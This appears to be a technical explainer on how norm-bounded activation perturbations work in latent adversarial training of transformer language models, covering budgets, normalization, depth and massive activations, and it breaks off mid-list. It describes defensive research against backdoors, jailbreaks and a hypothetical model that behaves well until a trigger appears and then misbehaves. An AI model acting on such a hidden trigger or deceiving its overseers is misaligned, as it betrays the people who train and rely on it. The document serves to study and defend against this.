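# What a norm-bounded perturbation in a transformer's activation space corresponds to

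## The residual stream, and what it means to perturb it within a budget

A transformer, the neural network behind nearly all current large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Llama-2-7B, a much-studied open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates. Several safety methods add a disturbance to these activations while the model runs, either to train the model to behave well despite it or to test whether the model does. Researchers cap the length of the disturbance, hoping that a model that withstands everything under the cap will also withstand failures nobody has found yet. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on which disturbances fall under the cap, and this is hard to tell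 from a number such as 2.0 alone.

A layer does not overwrite the activation it reads. It adds to it. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the step from one layer to the next as

h(new) = h(old) + a + m

where a is the output of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and m is the output of its MLP block, a small network that works on each token separately. The running total for each token is the residual stream. Since the stream is a sum, a vector added at layer 8 is still part of the total at layer 9, and it stays there unless a later block writes something that cancels it.

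A vector added at a few tokens also perturbs any token that later attends to them. He and colleagues consider a defence that repairs only the last token's activation and prove that the attention output at that token can still shift in the next layer. Their lower bound on the shift uses the sum of the earlier tokens' perturbations, each multiplied by the layer's value matrix and by the attention weight the last token gives it. The size of the shift is at least the length of this sum, minus two error terms, one for the imperfect repair and one for changes in the attention weights.

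### Norms, balls and pixels

A perturbation is a vector δ added to an activation h, so that the rest of the model receives h + δ. A norm measures the size of δ. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. The budget ε is the largest norm a perturbation may have, and the set of all h + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is the ball around h. This ball is a solid sphere under the L2 norm and a cube with sides of length 2ε under the L-infinity norm.

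In thousands of dimensions, the L2 ball and the L-infinity cube are very different shapes. A perturbation that moves each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.1 has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 6.4, because √4096 is 64. An L2 budget of 6.4 permits this perturbation, but it also permits a move of 6.4 along a single coordinate, which is 64 times what the cube with ε = 0.1 allows.

A paper also needs to state whether its budget applies to each token's vector or to the activations of the whole prompt, because the usual shorthand ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε does not specify which. In a 100-token prompt, a limit of ε on each token allows a total perturbation of length up to 10ε, since the squares of the hundred lengths add up. A limit of ε on the whole prompt allows a total length of at most ε, shared across all the tokens.

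Researchers took this way of setting limits from image recognition, where it is easy to interpret. Colour values run from 0 to 255 at every pixel of every picture, so an L-infinity budget of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16 levels. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), on attacks against chatbots that read images, tests budgets from 4/255 to 32/255 and describes the largest as far above what usually counts as imperceptible. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the permitted set to capture perceptual similarity between images, and left fuller notions of similarity to future work. The ball therefore only approximated perceptual similarity even for images, but anyone could check the approximation by comparing the original and perturbed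 pictures.

Activations, unlike pixels, don't share a common scale. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) points out that a simple norm is reasonable for pixels because they all have comparable distributions, whereas each neuron inside a network may have its own. A shift of 0.5 may be trivial in one coordinate and far outside the usual range in another. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) calls the spherical ball "arguably unnatural" for activations, which vary more along some directions than others. Both papers also tried budgets rescaled to that variation. A person also can't look at h and h + δ and judge whether they are "the same", as they could with two images, so the standard for equivalence has to come from the model's own behaviour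 or from the inputs that produce the activations.

### The objective of latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for the weights that do best when someone else picks the worst permitted change to each input. Latent adversarial training (LAT) keeps the structure and moves the change inside the network. Casper and colleagues split the model in two: f turns an input x into activations at some chosen layer, and g turns those activations into an output. With θ for the weights of both parts, y for the right answer and L for the loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse), the LAT objective is

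min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) ]

In the inner maximization, the adversary finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss on training example i. The outer minimization adjusts the model's weights to keep that loss small. If the worst loss in the ball really were small, no perturbation in the ball could cause a failure. This guarantee is the appeal of the formulation, but it doesn't cover perturbations outside the ball.

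Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

1. Start with δ at zero or at a random point in the ball.
2. Run the model on h + δ, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which is the direction in which a tiny change of δ raises the loss fastest.
3. Move δ a small step that way. Mądry and colleagues, who worked with L-infinity budgets, used only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so that every pixel moves by the same amount.
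4. Project back into the ball. Under L2, if δ has grown longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖δ‖: with ε = 2 and a length of 2.5, every coordinate shrinks to 0.8 of its value. Under L-infinity, cut any coordinate that lies outside the range from −ε to ε back to the nearer end.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then update the weights against the δ that results.

Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and He and colleagues estimate that an eight-step attack takes about two thirds of the computation in LAT.

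To test how good the approximation is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs, so this is weak evidence about the residual stream of a language model, where attacks run for 8 or 16 steps.

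A short search may not reach the edge of the ball. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models from leaking protected information, reports 8 steps, an inner learning rate of 0.001 and an L2 radius of 2.0. If every step moved each coordinate by at most the learning rate, as a sign step does, eight steps would move it by at most 0.008. In 4,096 dimensions, one token's perturbation would then have a length of at most about 0.5, so a per-token radius of 2.0 would never limit the search. With other update rules, the distance depends on the size of the gradients. The stated ε is an upper limit on the perturbations covered in training, which may have included only a small region near the centre.

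### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The objective above is untargeted. The adversary raises the loss on the correct output and has no preference about what comes out in its place, so a perturbation that reduces the model to gibberish can score as well as one that brings out competent harm. Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack targeted: δ lowers the loss on one particular bad output. In their jailbreak experiments each training prompt came with a harmful completion r and a harmless one c, and the adversary minimized

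−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

with both probabilities computed under the perturbation. The weights then trained on the mirror image of this expression, with r and c swapped, plus a term on benign prompts with no perturbation present, which protects the model's ordinary usefulness. The adversary perturbed only the tokens of the prompt, because it and the model were working toward different completions. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, each with its own ε.

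Both kinds of attack can use the same ball, but they find different points in it. A targeted search requires the developer to know roughly what the harmful output looks like, but not which input causes it. This distinction matters for a method meant to catch unforeseen failures.

### From hard-to-find inputs to perturbed activations

Researchers first perturbed hidden layers to strengthen image classifiers. The safety argument for doing so addresses a different worry, that a model might misbehave on inputs that training can't construct. Casper and colleagues credit this argument to posts by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger in 2019 and by Adam Jermyn in 2022. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, takes up Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody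 had factored. Ordinary adversarial training cannot expose such a model, because building the input that triggers the bad behavior would require factoring the number. But if the factors were ever published, the model would easily recognize them and stop behaving well.

Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it produce a description of a situation, which Hubinger calls a pseudo-input, instead of an actual input. A perturbed activation can serve as a pseudo-input. The model presumably has an internal state that represents "the factors are here", and writing that state in directly requires no factoring. In LAT, though, the adversary can reach that state only if it lies within a distance ε of the original activation.

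Christiano set two conditions on a useful relaxation. The adversary should be able to easily find a pseudo-input that exposes bad behaviour, if any exists, and it should remain feasible for the model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs. In LAT, the budget therefore has to be large enough to include the states that expose bad behaviour, but small enough that the adversary can't replace the activation outright. If the adversary could do that, no model could pass, because a large enough vector near the final layer can make a model output almost any word.

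Hubinger's version also multiplies the chance that the model misbehaves in a described situation by the chance that the situation comes up in deployment, so far-fetched descriptions count for little. LAT dropped this weighting. Its norm ball limits a perturbation's length regardless of direction, so a perturbation toward a state that will occur every day in deployment uses as much of the budget as an equally long one toward a state that will never occur.

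Casper and colleagues use the perturbation to stand in for inputs that nobody has thought of, and say explicitly that they do not expect anyone to attack the activations themselves. The threat they address is a gap between development and deployment that the developer cannot specify in advance, such as a backdoor or a new kind of attack. They also note that some perturbed states correspond to no real input, and they think this is what gives LAT a chance of covering failures the developer missed. To keep the attack in relevant regions, they also clip perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest unperturbed values in the current batch. The permitted set is therefore the part of the ball inside a box that changes from batch to batch.

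ε is hard to set under this threat model because it doesn't describe the limits of a real attacker, as it would if the attacker edited pixels. Casper and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that it is "difficult to interpret the meaning of the perturbation size", or to select it on principle. In their main experiments, they tried many budgets and compared the resulting trade-offs between clean and robust performance. To compare layers fairly, they switched to a relative budget, a fixed proportion of the activations' norm in each batch.

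Later work has mostly set the budget as an absolute number chosen by trial. Sheshadri and colleagues swept over values in every experiment. When they trained a model to forget dangerous knowledge, they had to use a smaller radius for attacks at an earlier layer, because otherwise the adversary completely prevented the forgetting. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sets an L2 limit of 6.0 at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24, three times the radius in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. One cannot tell which of these two limits allows the stronger disturbance without knowing the norms of the activations being perturbed.

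*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) chose the L2 radius ε on one model, Qwen3-8B, and reused it unchanged on other model families. Attacks on the trained model succeeded less often as ε grew, with clearly diminishing returns beyond ε = 1, and the paper concludes that the exact value matters little within the useful range. That seems fair as practical advice, but it doesn't explain much about what ε represents. The results would level off if the outer part of the ball held no new failures, but also if the search never reached that part.

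### Three failures to compare against the ball

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues worked with five models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully when the input contained a keyword such as "SpyL4bb", and LAT weakened these backdoors without access to the keywords. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse; persuasion, role-play, rare languages and apparent nonsense have all worked. Misgeneralization is behaviour that fits the training data but follows the wrong rule or goal on new inputs. Hubinger describes its most worrying form, in which a model competently pursues the wrong objective in unfamiliar conditions.

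Each of these produces a measurable change in the residual stream. If a model behaves well on an input x but fails on a counterpart x′, such as the same prompt with the trigger added, the change at a given layer and matching token is the vector h(x′) − h(x). If this vector is shorter than ε, the ball contains the real failure. If it is longer, some perturbation inside the ball may still cause the same behaviour, and training against that substitute may or may not repair the original. The rest of the ball may consist of states that no text produces. Which of the changes seen in real failures does the ball contain, and does it contain workable substitutes for the others?

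## How normalization and depth change the size of a fixed budget

Whether the ball contains a given failure depends partly on the length of the activation at its centre. A perturbation of length 6 barely changes an activation of length 100, but it can replace more than half of one of length 10. Normalization makes this ratio matter even more. In most current language models, the residual stream is rescaled to a standard size before each attention or MLP block reads it, and this rescaling determines which part of a perturbation reaches the block and how strongly.

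### What RMSNorm lets through

Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use RMSNorm (root mean square normalization). RMSNorm divides an activation h by the root mean square of its d coordinates, which equals ‖h‖/√d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a gain learned in training. With diag(g) for the diagonal matrix of gains and ĥ = h/‖h‖ for the direction of h,

RMSNorm(h) = √d · diag(g) · ĥ

The length of h has dropped out, so doubling an activation changes nothing in what the next block reads. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes no difference at ordinary lengths.)

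Now add a small perturbation δ. The length of h changes by about ĥᵀδ, the component of δ along h. Dividing h + δ by the new length, and keeping only terms of first order in δ, gives

(h + δ)/‖h + δ‖ ≈ ĥ + (I − ĥĥᵀ)δ / ‖h‖

The matrix I − ĥĥᵀ removes the component of δ along h and leaves the rest alone. Multiplying by √d and the gains, as RMSNorm does, yields the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in the input into the resulting change in the output:

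J = (√d/‖h‖) · diag(g) · (I − ĥĥᵀ)

Normalization therefore removes the part of δ parallel to h before it reaches the next block. It scales the part perpendicular to h by √d/‖h‖, where √d is 64 in a model with 4,096 coordinates. If every gain is 1, a perpendicular perturbation of length 1 reaches the next block with length 6.4 when ‖h‖ is 10, and 0.64 when ‖h‖ is 100.

Losing the radial part of δ limits an adversary only slightly, because h is one direction among 4,096 and a random δ has only about 1/64 of its length along h. Dividing by ‖h‖ affects the budget far more.

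### The budget as a largest angle

The Jacobian describes small perturbations only, but the exact answer for larger ones is also simple. RMSNorm keeps nothing of h except its direction, so for the next block an L2 ball around h amounts to a cone of directions around ĥ. The edge of the cone is a line from the origin that just touches the ball. This line, the vector h and a radius of the ball form a right-angled triangle, with h as the longest side and the radius opposite the angle at the origin. Hence

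largest angle = arcsin(ε/‖h‖)

as long as ε is smaller than ‖h‖. If ε is larger, the ball contains the origin, and the adversary can point the activation in any direction at all.

A perturbation of norm at most ε = 6 can turn an activation of length 10 by up to about 37°, but it can turn an activation of length 100 by only about 3.4°. With gains of 1 and 4,096 coordinates, normalization always gives the vector that the next block reads a length of 64. The perturbation can therefore move that vector by up to about 40 in the first case and by less than 4 in the second.

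The perturbation that turns h furthest points partly backward as well as sideways. With ‖h‖ = 10, a purely sideways push of 6 turns the activation by 31°. To reach 37°, the adversary has to push 4.8 sideways and 3.6 backward, which also shortens the activation from 10 to 8. The formula gives the angle before the gains act, and the gains magnify a turn toward coordinates where they are large.

### What the radial part does later

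RMSNorm removes the radial part only from the next block's input. The radial part stays in the residual stream, which bypasses RMSNorm and to which the block adds its output. Suppose h has length 10 and the next block adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The stream then turns by 27°. If a radial perturbation of length 6 has stretched h to 16, the block still adds the same vector, but the stream turns by only 17°. If the perturbation has shrunk h to 4, the stream turns by 51°.

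A radial perturbation changes how much the outputs of later blocks count relative to what the stream already holds, and after one block it has become a difference in direction. It has no effect only when applied after the last block, because nothing more is added to the stream and the final normalization removes the change in length.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and many other older models use, differs slightly. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, applies the gains and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean removes a second direction, the one in which all coordinates move by the same amount. If P is the matrix that subtracts the mean and u is the direction of Ph, the Jacobian is

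J = (√d/‖Ph‖) · diag(g) · (P − uuᵀ)

The formula for the largest angle still holds with ‖Ph‖ in place of ‖h‖.

The position of the normalization makes a bigger difference. The original 2017 transformer normalized the stream itself after adding each block's output. Apart from the effect of the gains, the stream in such a model has the same length at every layer, so a fixed ε is about the same fraction of it throughout. The next block reads h + δ before any further normalization, so its input includes the radial part of δ. Google's Gemma 2 models normalize the input and output of each block, but not the stream itself. A perturbation can then change the direction of the vector that a block writes, but can hardly lengthen it, because the second normalization resets the length.

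### Norms grow with depth

In models that normalize only the input of each block, nothing holds the L2 norm of the residual stream constant, and it usually grows. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm rises by about 4.5% per layer at nearly every position across dozens of prompts. Over 48 layers this compounds to a factor of about eight (1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3). The growth is steadiest between layers 5 and 41. The first position in the text doesn't follow this pattern and has a far larger norm.

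The length of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL grows from about 30 to more than 200. A budget of 6 would allow a turn of up to about 11.5° near the start and 1.7° near the end. The outputs of the MLP blocks grow at a similar rate, from roughly 10 to roughly 100, so the same budget is more than half the length of an early block's output and about 6% of a late one's.

If the residual stream carries a perturbation unchanged from layer 8 to layer 48, the perturbation shrinks almost sixfold relative to the stream, because the stream's norm grows. Blocks along the way may amplify or counteract it, depending on the Jacobian of the whole remaining network.

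The proposed explanation for the growth is that normalization makes old features hard to erase. To erase a feature from the stream, a block would have to write the opposite vector at exactly the right size, but the normalized stream it reads doesn't contain that size. It is easier to make each new contribution 4.5% larger than the last, so that after enough layers the old features make up only a small share of the total.

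Some evidence suggests that the growth comes from the weights. The matrices that attention uses to write to the stream grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When MLP blocks are given random inputs of standard size, their outputs also grow at this rate, at least from layer 30 to layer 43. Explanations for why training produces such weights are still speculative. The pattern isn't universal. In the smallest GPT-2 models, the norm grows faster than exponentially, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI it falls in the last layers, so some cancellation must be possible after all.

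### How much norms vary in current models

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured activation norms in seven open-weight models on ten kinds of text, from news and computer code to biomedical questions. Norms increase with depth in these models too. They also measured how much norms vary within the layer three quarters of the way through each model. The table gives the coefficients of variation of these norms (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean), averaged over the ten kinds of text and rounded.

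| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6% | 365% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8% | 221% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

At the last prompt token, activation norms are nearly constant in the Llama and Qwen models. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, found the same on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. After they divided each norm by the average for its layer, the coefficient of variation was between 2.5% and 7.3% in the four models they studied. With so little spread, an absolute budget at one layer is nearly equivalent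 to an angular one. If norms average 100 and have a standard deviation of 8, ε = 6 allows a maximum rotation of between 3.2° and 3.7° for activations whose norms are within one standard deviation of the mean.

In Gemma 2, by contrast, the coefficient of variation at the last prompt token ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the additional normalization after each block causes this. At the average of 53%, the same calculation gives a range from 2.2° to 7.3°, so a budget that is nearly uniform in Llama can be three times as strict for one Gemma prompt as for another.

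The middle column matters most for latent adversarial training, because the adversary in Sheshadri and colleagues' method perturbs every token of the prompt. Much of the spread in that column comes from a few positions at the start of the text where activations have extremely large norms, so any ordinary ε barely changes their direction.

### Absolute and relative budgets

An absolute budget uses the same ε everywhere, which makes it easy to report and copy, but the largest angle it allows changes with the layer, token and model. A relative budget sets ε = ρ‖h‖, a fraction ρ of the activation's norm, so the largest angle is always arcsin ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a perturbation can turn any activation by up to 5.7°. In GPT-2 XL, ε = 6 allows a turn of 11.5° near the start, and a developer would have to raise ε to about 40 to allow the same turn near the end.

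The relative budget has this property only if each activation's own norm sets its limit. A limit based on the average norm of a whole prompt or batch does not have it, because a few extreme tokens can distort the average. Suppose a prompt has 99 tokens with a norm of 10 and a first token with a norm of 1,000. Ten percent of the mean norm is about 2, a fifth of an ordinary activation's norm. Ten percent of the root-mean-square norm is about 10, the full norm of an ordinary activation, so the adversary could replace 99 of the 100 activations entirely. These numbers are invented, but their coefficient of variation, about 495%, is close to the one in the table for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

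Perturbations that change an activation's direction by the same angle still don't have the same effect at every layer. An early perturbation passes through many blocks that may amplify or correct it, while a late one acts on the output almost directly. A relative budget accounts for differences in activation norm between layers, but not for this difference in depth.

### Several layers, several tokens

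When an adversary perturbs several layers, each with its own ε, the perturbations add up in the residual stream. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* uses a limit of 6 at each of five places: the embedding, where tokens first become vectors, and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. If all five perturbations are at full size and point the same way, their sum has a length of 30 by layer 30. If they are at right angles to one another, it has a length of 13.4. In a stream of length 100, these sums can turn the vector by 17° and 7.7° respectively, compared with 3.4° for a single perturbation of 6. These figures count only the added vectors, not the changes they cause in the outputs of the blocks in between.

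The embedding needs separate attention because the residual stream's norm is usually smallest there. If a model's token embeddings have norms below 6, an adversary with ε = 6 per token could replace each embedding outright.

If the limit ε applies to the whole prompt, splitting it equally across T tokens gives each one ε/√T, so the budget per token shrinks as the prompt gets longer. In a 100-token prompt with ε = 6, each token gets 0.6, which can turn an activation of length 10 by up to 3.4°. A per-token limit of 6 allows up to 37° at every token at once. Under the whole-prompt limit, an adversary can still turn one token's activation by 37°, but only by using the entire budget on it. Tokens with short activations are the easiest targets under this limit, because a perturbation of a given size can turn them by a larger angle.

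Sheshadri and colleagues define a prompt's activations as a matrix with one row per token, and write the constraint as ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for training example i. The subscript suggests a single limit for the whole example, but the constraint could also be read as a limit on each row.

### Which layers and radii LAT studies have used

Published work on LAT in language models has mostly spread its perturbations over the depth of the network:

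| Study | Models | Perturbed layers | L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 | several values |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B | 8, 16, 24, 30 | chosen by sweep, separate limit per layer |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoors | five models with implanted backdoors | 4, 12, 20, 28 | chosen by sweep |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6 |
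| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | embedding, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6 |

Casper and colleagues tested different layers and chose a relatively early one in each transformer: layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat, and layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa, a text classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, and used four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. In one of their unlearning experiments, however, they got the best results from perturbing the activations just before the layer that the unlearning method modified.

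The same layer number marks a different relative depth in models with different numbers of layers. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), close to the end of Gemma-2-2B (26) and little more than halfway through Gemma-2-9B (42). With ε fixed at 6 and norms that rise with depth, the same row of the table corresponds to a different set of angles for each model.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* tests the effects of layer and radius most directly. It trains a model to disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people" while an adversary perturbs the activations to make it agree. Harmful requests appear only in the evaluation. In an experiment on Qwen3-8B, the adversary attacked one layer at a time. Training against attacks at layers 8 to 16 reduced the success of harmful requests the most, while training against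 attacks at the embedding or the final layers helped markedly less. Training against attacks at all five places together reached a given level of robustness in fewer steps than training against attacks at any single layer.

The paper's explanation is that personality-related abstractions sit at intermediate depth, after the layers that process wording and before those that determine the output. Geometry could also explain the weak attacks at the final layers. If norms in Qwen3-8B rise with depth as they do in other models, the fixed budget could rotate the activations by only a smaller angle there, which would have weakened the attacks even if the relevant abstractions were just as accessible. The poor result at the embedding doesn't fit this account, because the residual stream's norm should be smallest there and the angle largest. Repeating the experiment with a budget proportional to the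 activation norm would separate the two explanations for the late layers.

The paper's plateau beyond ε = 1 may come from a search too short to reach the edge of the ball. The paper uses a radius of 6 because it lies well inside this plateau, and its adversary takes 16 steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* also uses 16 steps, with an inner learning rate of 0.001. With sign steps, that would move one token's activation by at most about 1.0 in 4,096 dimensions. A per-token limit of 6 would then have no effect, and a limit of 6 on the whole prompt would matter only for prompts of about 35 tokens or more. If the personality experiments used a similar learning rate and a per-token limit, their plateau would begin at about the largest distance the search could reach, and a radius of 6 would overstate the size of the perturbations tried in training.

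The same value also worked on other models. On Mistral-7B, eight training steps with ε = 6 and no retuning cut attack success by an average of 82% across six kinds of attack, although a third of direct harmful requests still succeeded. This is weak evidence that the ball covers comparable disturbances in different models, because a method that works across a wide range of ε would transfer even if the perturbation angles differed severalfold between models.

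### Separating angle from norm

Treating the budget as an angle assumes that behaviour depends mainly on the direction of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They built each steering direction from 256 pairs of contrasting texts by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. The concepts were truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment.

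To find where the information about a concept sits, they first trained three linear classifiers for each concept, one on the raw activation, one on the activation scaled to length 1, and one on the norm alone. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier trained on raw activations identified the sentiment of short film-review excerpts with 92.5% accuracy, the one trained on scaled activations with 92.4%, and the one trained on norms with 53.4%, little better than guessing. The pattern was the same for the other models and concepts, even for Gemma, so a norm can vary a great deal without carrying information about the concept.

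They then steered activations to a fixed concept score γ, the cosine of the angle between the activation and the concept direction. If an activation h starts with a score of 0, the shortest perturbation that raises the score to γ has length γ‖h‖, because the largest turn the ball allows must be at least the turn needed to reach γ. The four targets, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, would therefore require budgets of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the activation's length. For an activation of length 100 that starts at 0, a ball with ε = 6 contains no state with a score above 0.06, which rules out even the mildest steering in the study. An adversary may still find more sensitive directions than these averaged ones.

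At the same γ, the researchers compared an intervention that restores the original norm with one that adds only as much of the steering vector as the target requires. Both leave the activation pointing in the same direction. At low γ, the two interventions behaved alike. At high γ, restoring the norm often sharply raised perplexity, meaning the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers then held the direction fixed and multiplied the norm by values between 0.9 and 1.2. At γ = 0.7, raising the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while success at the intended task stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the multipliers.

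Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed norm leaves too little room for everything else the activation represents, which is consistent with the arithmetic. If an activation starts with a concept score of 0, rotating it to 0.7 at constant length shrinks the rest of its content to 71% of its original size. Multiplying the rotated activation by 1.2 raises that to 86%. Steering by plain addition instead of rotation leaves it at 100%.

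In a Llama or Qwen model, however, this difference doesn't affect what the next block computes, because RMSNorm removes any common scale factor. The benefit must arise in later blocks, whose outputs change the direction of a longer residual stream less. The radial part of a perturbation is therefore useful to an adversary too. The perturbation that rotates an activation the most also shortens it, and an untargeted adversary, which benefits from incoherent output, could gain from both effects.

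Steering methods that change only the angle of activations provide similar evidence. Dalili and colleagues treat the activations at a layer as points on a sphere, measure the distance between two of them as an angle, and restore the original norm after every intervention. Their method improved helpfulness and truthfulness and reduced toxicity more than earlier steering methods in nearly all the combinations of model and task they tried, so a change of direction is evidently enough to alter these behaviours. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preserving the norm, because the method also adapts the direction and strength of steering to each input.

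The strength of an additive intervention proved hard to transfer between models, as an absolute budget is. When Aparin and Gaintseva calibrated methods to reach the same average concept score, the required length of the added vector depended heavily on the model's norms, and Gemma needed a much wider search. The required angle was far less sensitive to those norms.

Rotating activations by the same angle can still do different amounts of damage, depending on the direction. In another test, the researchers kept both the norm and the concept score fixed and rotated the rest of the activation. Perplexity rose with the size of the rotation, least for random directions and most for directions along which activations naturally vary the most. All of these experiments steered at one layer per model, three quarters of the way through, with vectors the researchers had chosen in advance. An adversary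 that searches for the worst direction might find larger differences.

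## Massive activations, outlier dimensions and coordinate-wise limits

A few tokens account for most of the spread in activation norms, and each has a large norm because of one or two very large coordinates. These coordinates can dominate the norms, standard deviations and ranges that a developer uses to compute a perturbation budget. They also make a limit on each coordinate especially hard to interpret.

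### Two kinds of extreme value

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value in the residual stream whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In an example from LLaMA-2-7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. In LLaMA-2-70B, some values exceed 15,000.

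The locations of massive activations depend little on the text. In LLaMA-2-7B, they occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. LLaMA-2-13B has them only at the first token. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-70B also have them at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "of".

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is unusually large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues identified these dimensions with a criterion that Tim Dettmers and colleagues had introduced in 2022. A coordinate qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 6 at more than 6% of tokens and 25% of layers, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

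This separation doesn't hold in every model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B exceeded 1,000 at the first token and was also large at most other tokens. A model can also have outlier dimensions without massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, the largest value in the residual stream was 38.5, yet coordinate 1572 was consistently unusually large across tokens.

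Peak activation values differ greatly between models of similar size. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports peaks of about 300 in Llama-3.1-8B and 9,000 in Qwen2.5-7B, all at the first token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports maximum values of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, probably because it recorded activations only at the words of a sentence, which excludes the special token that Llama's tokenizer puts before the first word. A developer who gathers statistics this way can miss massive activations that an adversary perturbing every token will encounter.

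### How a massive activation arises and persists

Massive activations come mainly from an early MLP block. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the block computes

MLP(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

where x is the normalized activation, the three W's are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The block therefore multiplies two quantities that can both grow with its input, so its output can grow with the input's square.

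Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. The early attention blocks turn its activation toward one particular direction. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and newlines reach the same direction by attending mostly to themselves.
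2. An early MLP block strongly amplifies the squared component along this direction and writes the result into a few coordinates. In LLaMA-2-7B, this happens in the second layer.
3. The residual stream carries the values forward. Later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates, so the values barely change through the middle of the network.
4. One or a few blocks near the end write values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel them. In coordinate 458 of Qwen2.5-7B, Raman and colleagues measured −9,057 in the early layers and +9,178 near the end.

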